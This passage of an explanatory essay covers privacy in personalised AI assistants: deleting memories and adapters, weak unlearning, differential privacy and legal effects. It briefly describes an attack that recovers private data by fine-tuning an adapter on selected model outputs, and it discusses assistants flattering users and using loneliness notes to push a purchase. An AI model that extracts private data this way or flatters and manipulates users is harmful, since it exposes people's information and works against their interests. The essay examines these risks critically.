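A memory note is the easiest thing to erase if the company finds every copy. The note may have an embedding, and its text may remain in logs, caches and the chat it came from. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly says that privacy guarantees for a model's weights are not enough if the memory, logs or caches are still exposed.

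A company can also delete a user vector or an adapter completely, because no other user depends on it. Removing a single comparison takes slightly more work. If the user in Lyon withdraws one of the eight comparisons in which she chose the short, agreeing response, the system can refit her vector to her nine remaining comparisons. Both weights then fall from 0.54 to 0.48, exactly as if she had never made that choice. An adapter has to be retrained without the deleted comparison, which is slower but still affects only her.

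Erasing a person's data from shared weights is much harder, because thousands of people's data shaped the same weights. The only method that clearly works is retraining without that person's data. This may be affordable for base reward functions, since the network that computes them can be small. A company could retrain it every few months and leave out everyone who has asked for erasure. Retraining a large language model after each request would be far too expensive.

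Unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, without retraining it from scratch. The developer alters the model, for example with extra training that makes the unwanted text less likely. But a model can stop producing information and still retain it. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and co-workers found that models still retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average after unlearning. When the team compressed the weights to four bits each, a routine way to save memory, the models retained 83%.

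*Sleeping Secrets* (2026) describes an attack that recovers private information from a model without using any real private records. The attacker has the model generate text, selects some of it, and trains a new adapter on the selection. A model that reveals no private information when questioned may therefore reveal some after further training. The paper concerns private data in models generally, so it is only indirect evidence about unlearning. Still, until unlearning methods reliably pass tests of this kind, a company shouldn't tell a user that unlearning has removed her influence from a large shared model.

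Differential privacy is a partial substitute because it limits a user's influence on the shared functions before she asks for anything. At ε = 0.1, those functions would be almost as likely to come out the same without her data. At ε = 10, the guarantee is too weak to support that claim by itself.

### A secret profile can still flatter

None of these methods changes how an assistant uses the profile it reads. The weight of 0.54 on agreement tilts answers towards flattery equally on the user's phone and on a server. Encrypted storage would not have prevented the flattery that Wang and colleagues measured, because a model has to read memories to use them.

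Secrecy can also make it harder to notice when a model flatters its users. OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's flattery within days, when everyone had the same model. If each person had a private adapter, the company would see neither the profile nor the answers. It could still test the system on invented profiles before release, and the user's phone could compare personalised answers with unpersonalised ones.

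Limits on how data is used address this more directly than keeping it secret does. Hahn and Alva (2026) argue in *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work* that developers should build such limits into the system, including rules for which memories an agent may use, whether data can move between contexts and when the user must confirm an action. For example, a rule that keeps notes about loneliness away from the shopping feature would prevent the Sunday coat offer, while encrypting the notes would not.

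### What the techniques change in law

| Technique | What it can change | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| User-level differential privacy for base functions | Supports a claim that the functions are anonymous | The company needs a legal ground to use the training choices, and each user's vector remains personal data |
| Profile kept on the phone | The company may not be the controller of a profile it cannot reach | Any question or context that the phone sends to a server |
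| Federated training | The company collects less data centrally, which helps with minimisation | Individual updates may be personal data, and the company still decides why and how to train |
| Short vector in place of an adapter | Less to store, and easier to explain and erase | Fitting the vector is still profiling |
| Deletion and retraining | Can satisfy a request for erasure | Copies elsewhere, and shared models that the company has not retrained |

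Differential privacy is the technique that most closely matches a legal test. The European authorities' draft test for anonymity compares results with and without one person's data, and a small ε limits that difference. A company that uses a large ε would need other evidence of anonymity, such as failed attempts to extract training data.

If the profile stays on the phone, where the company cannot access it, the app has to let the user view, correct and delete it herself.
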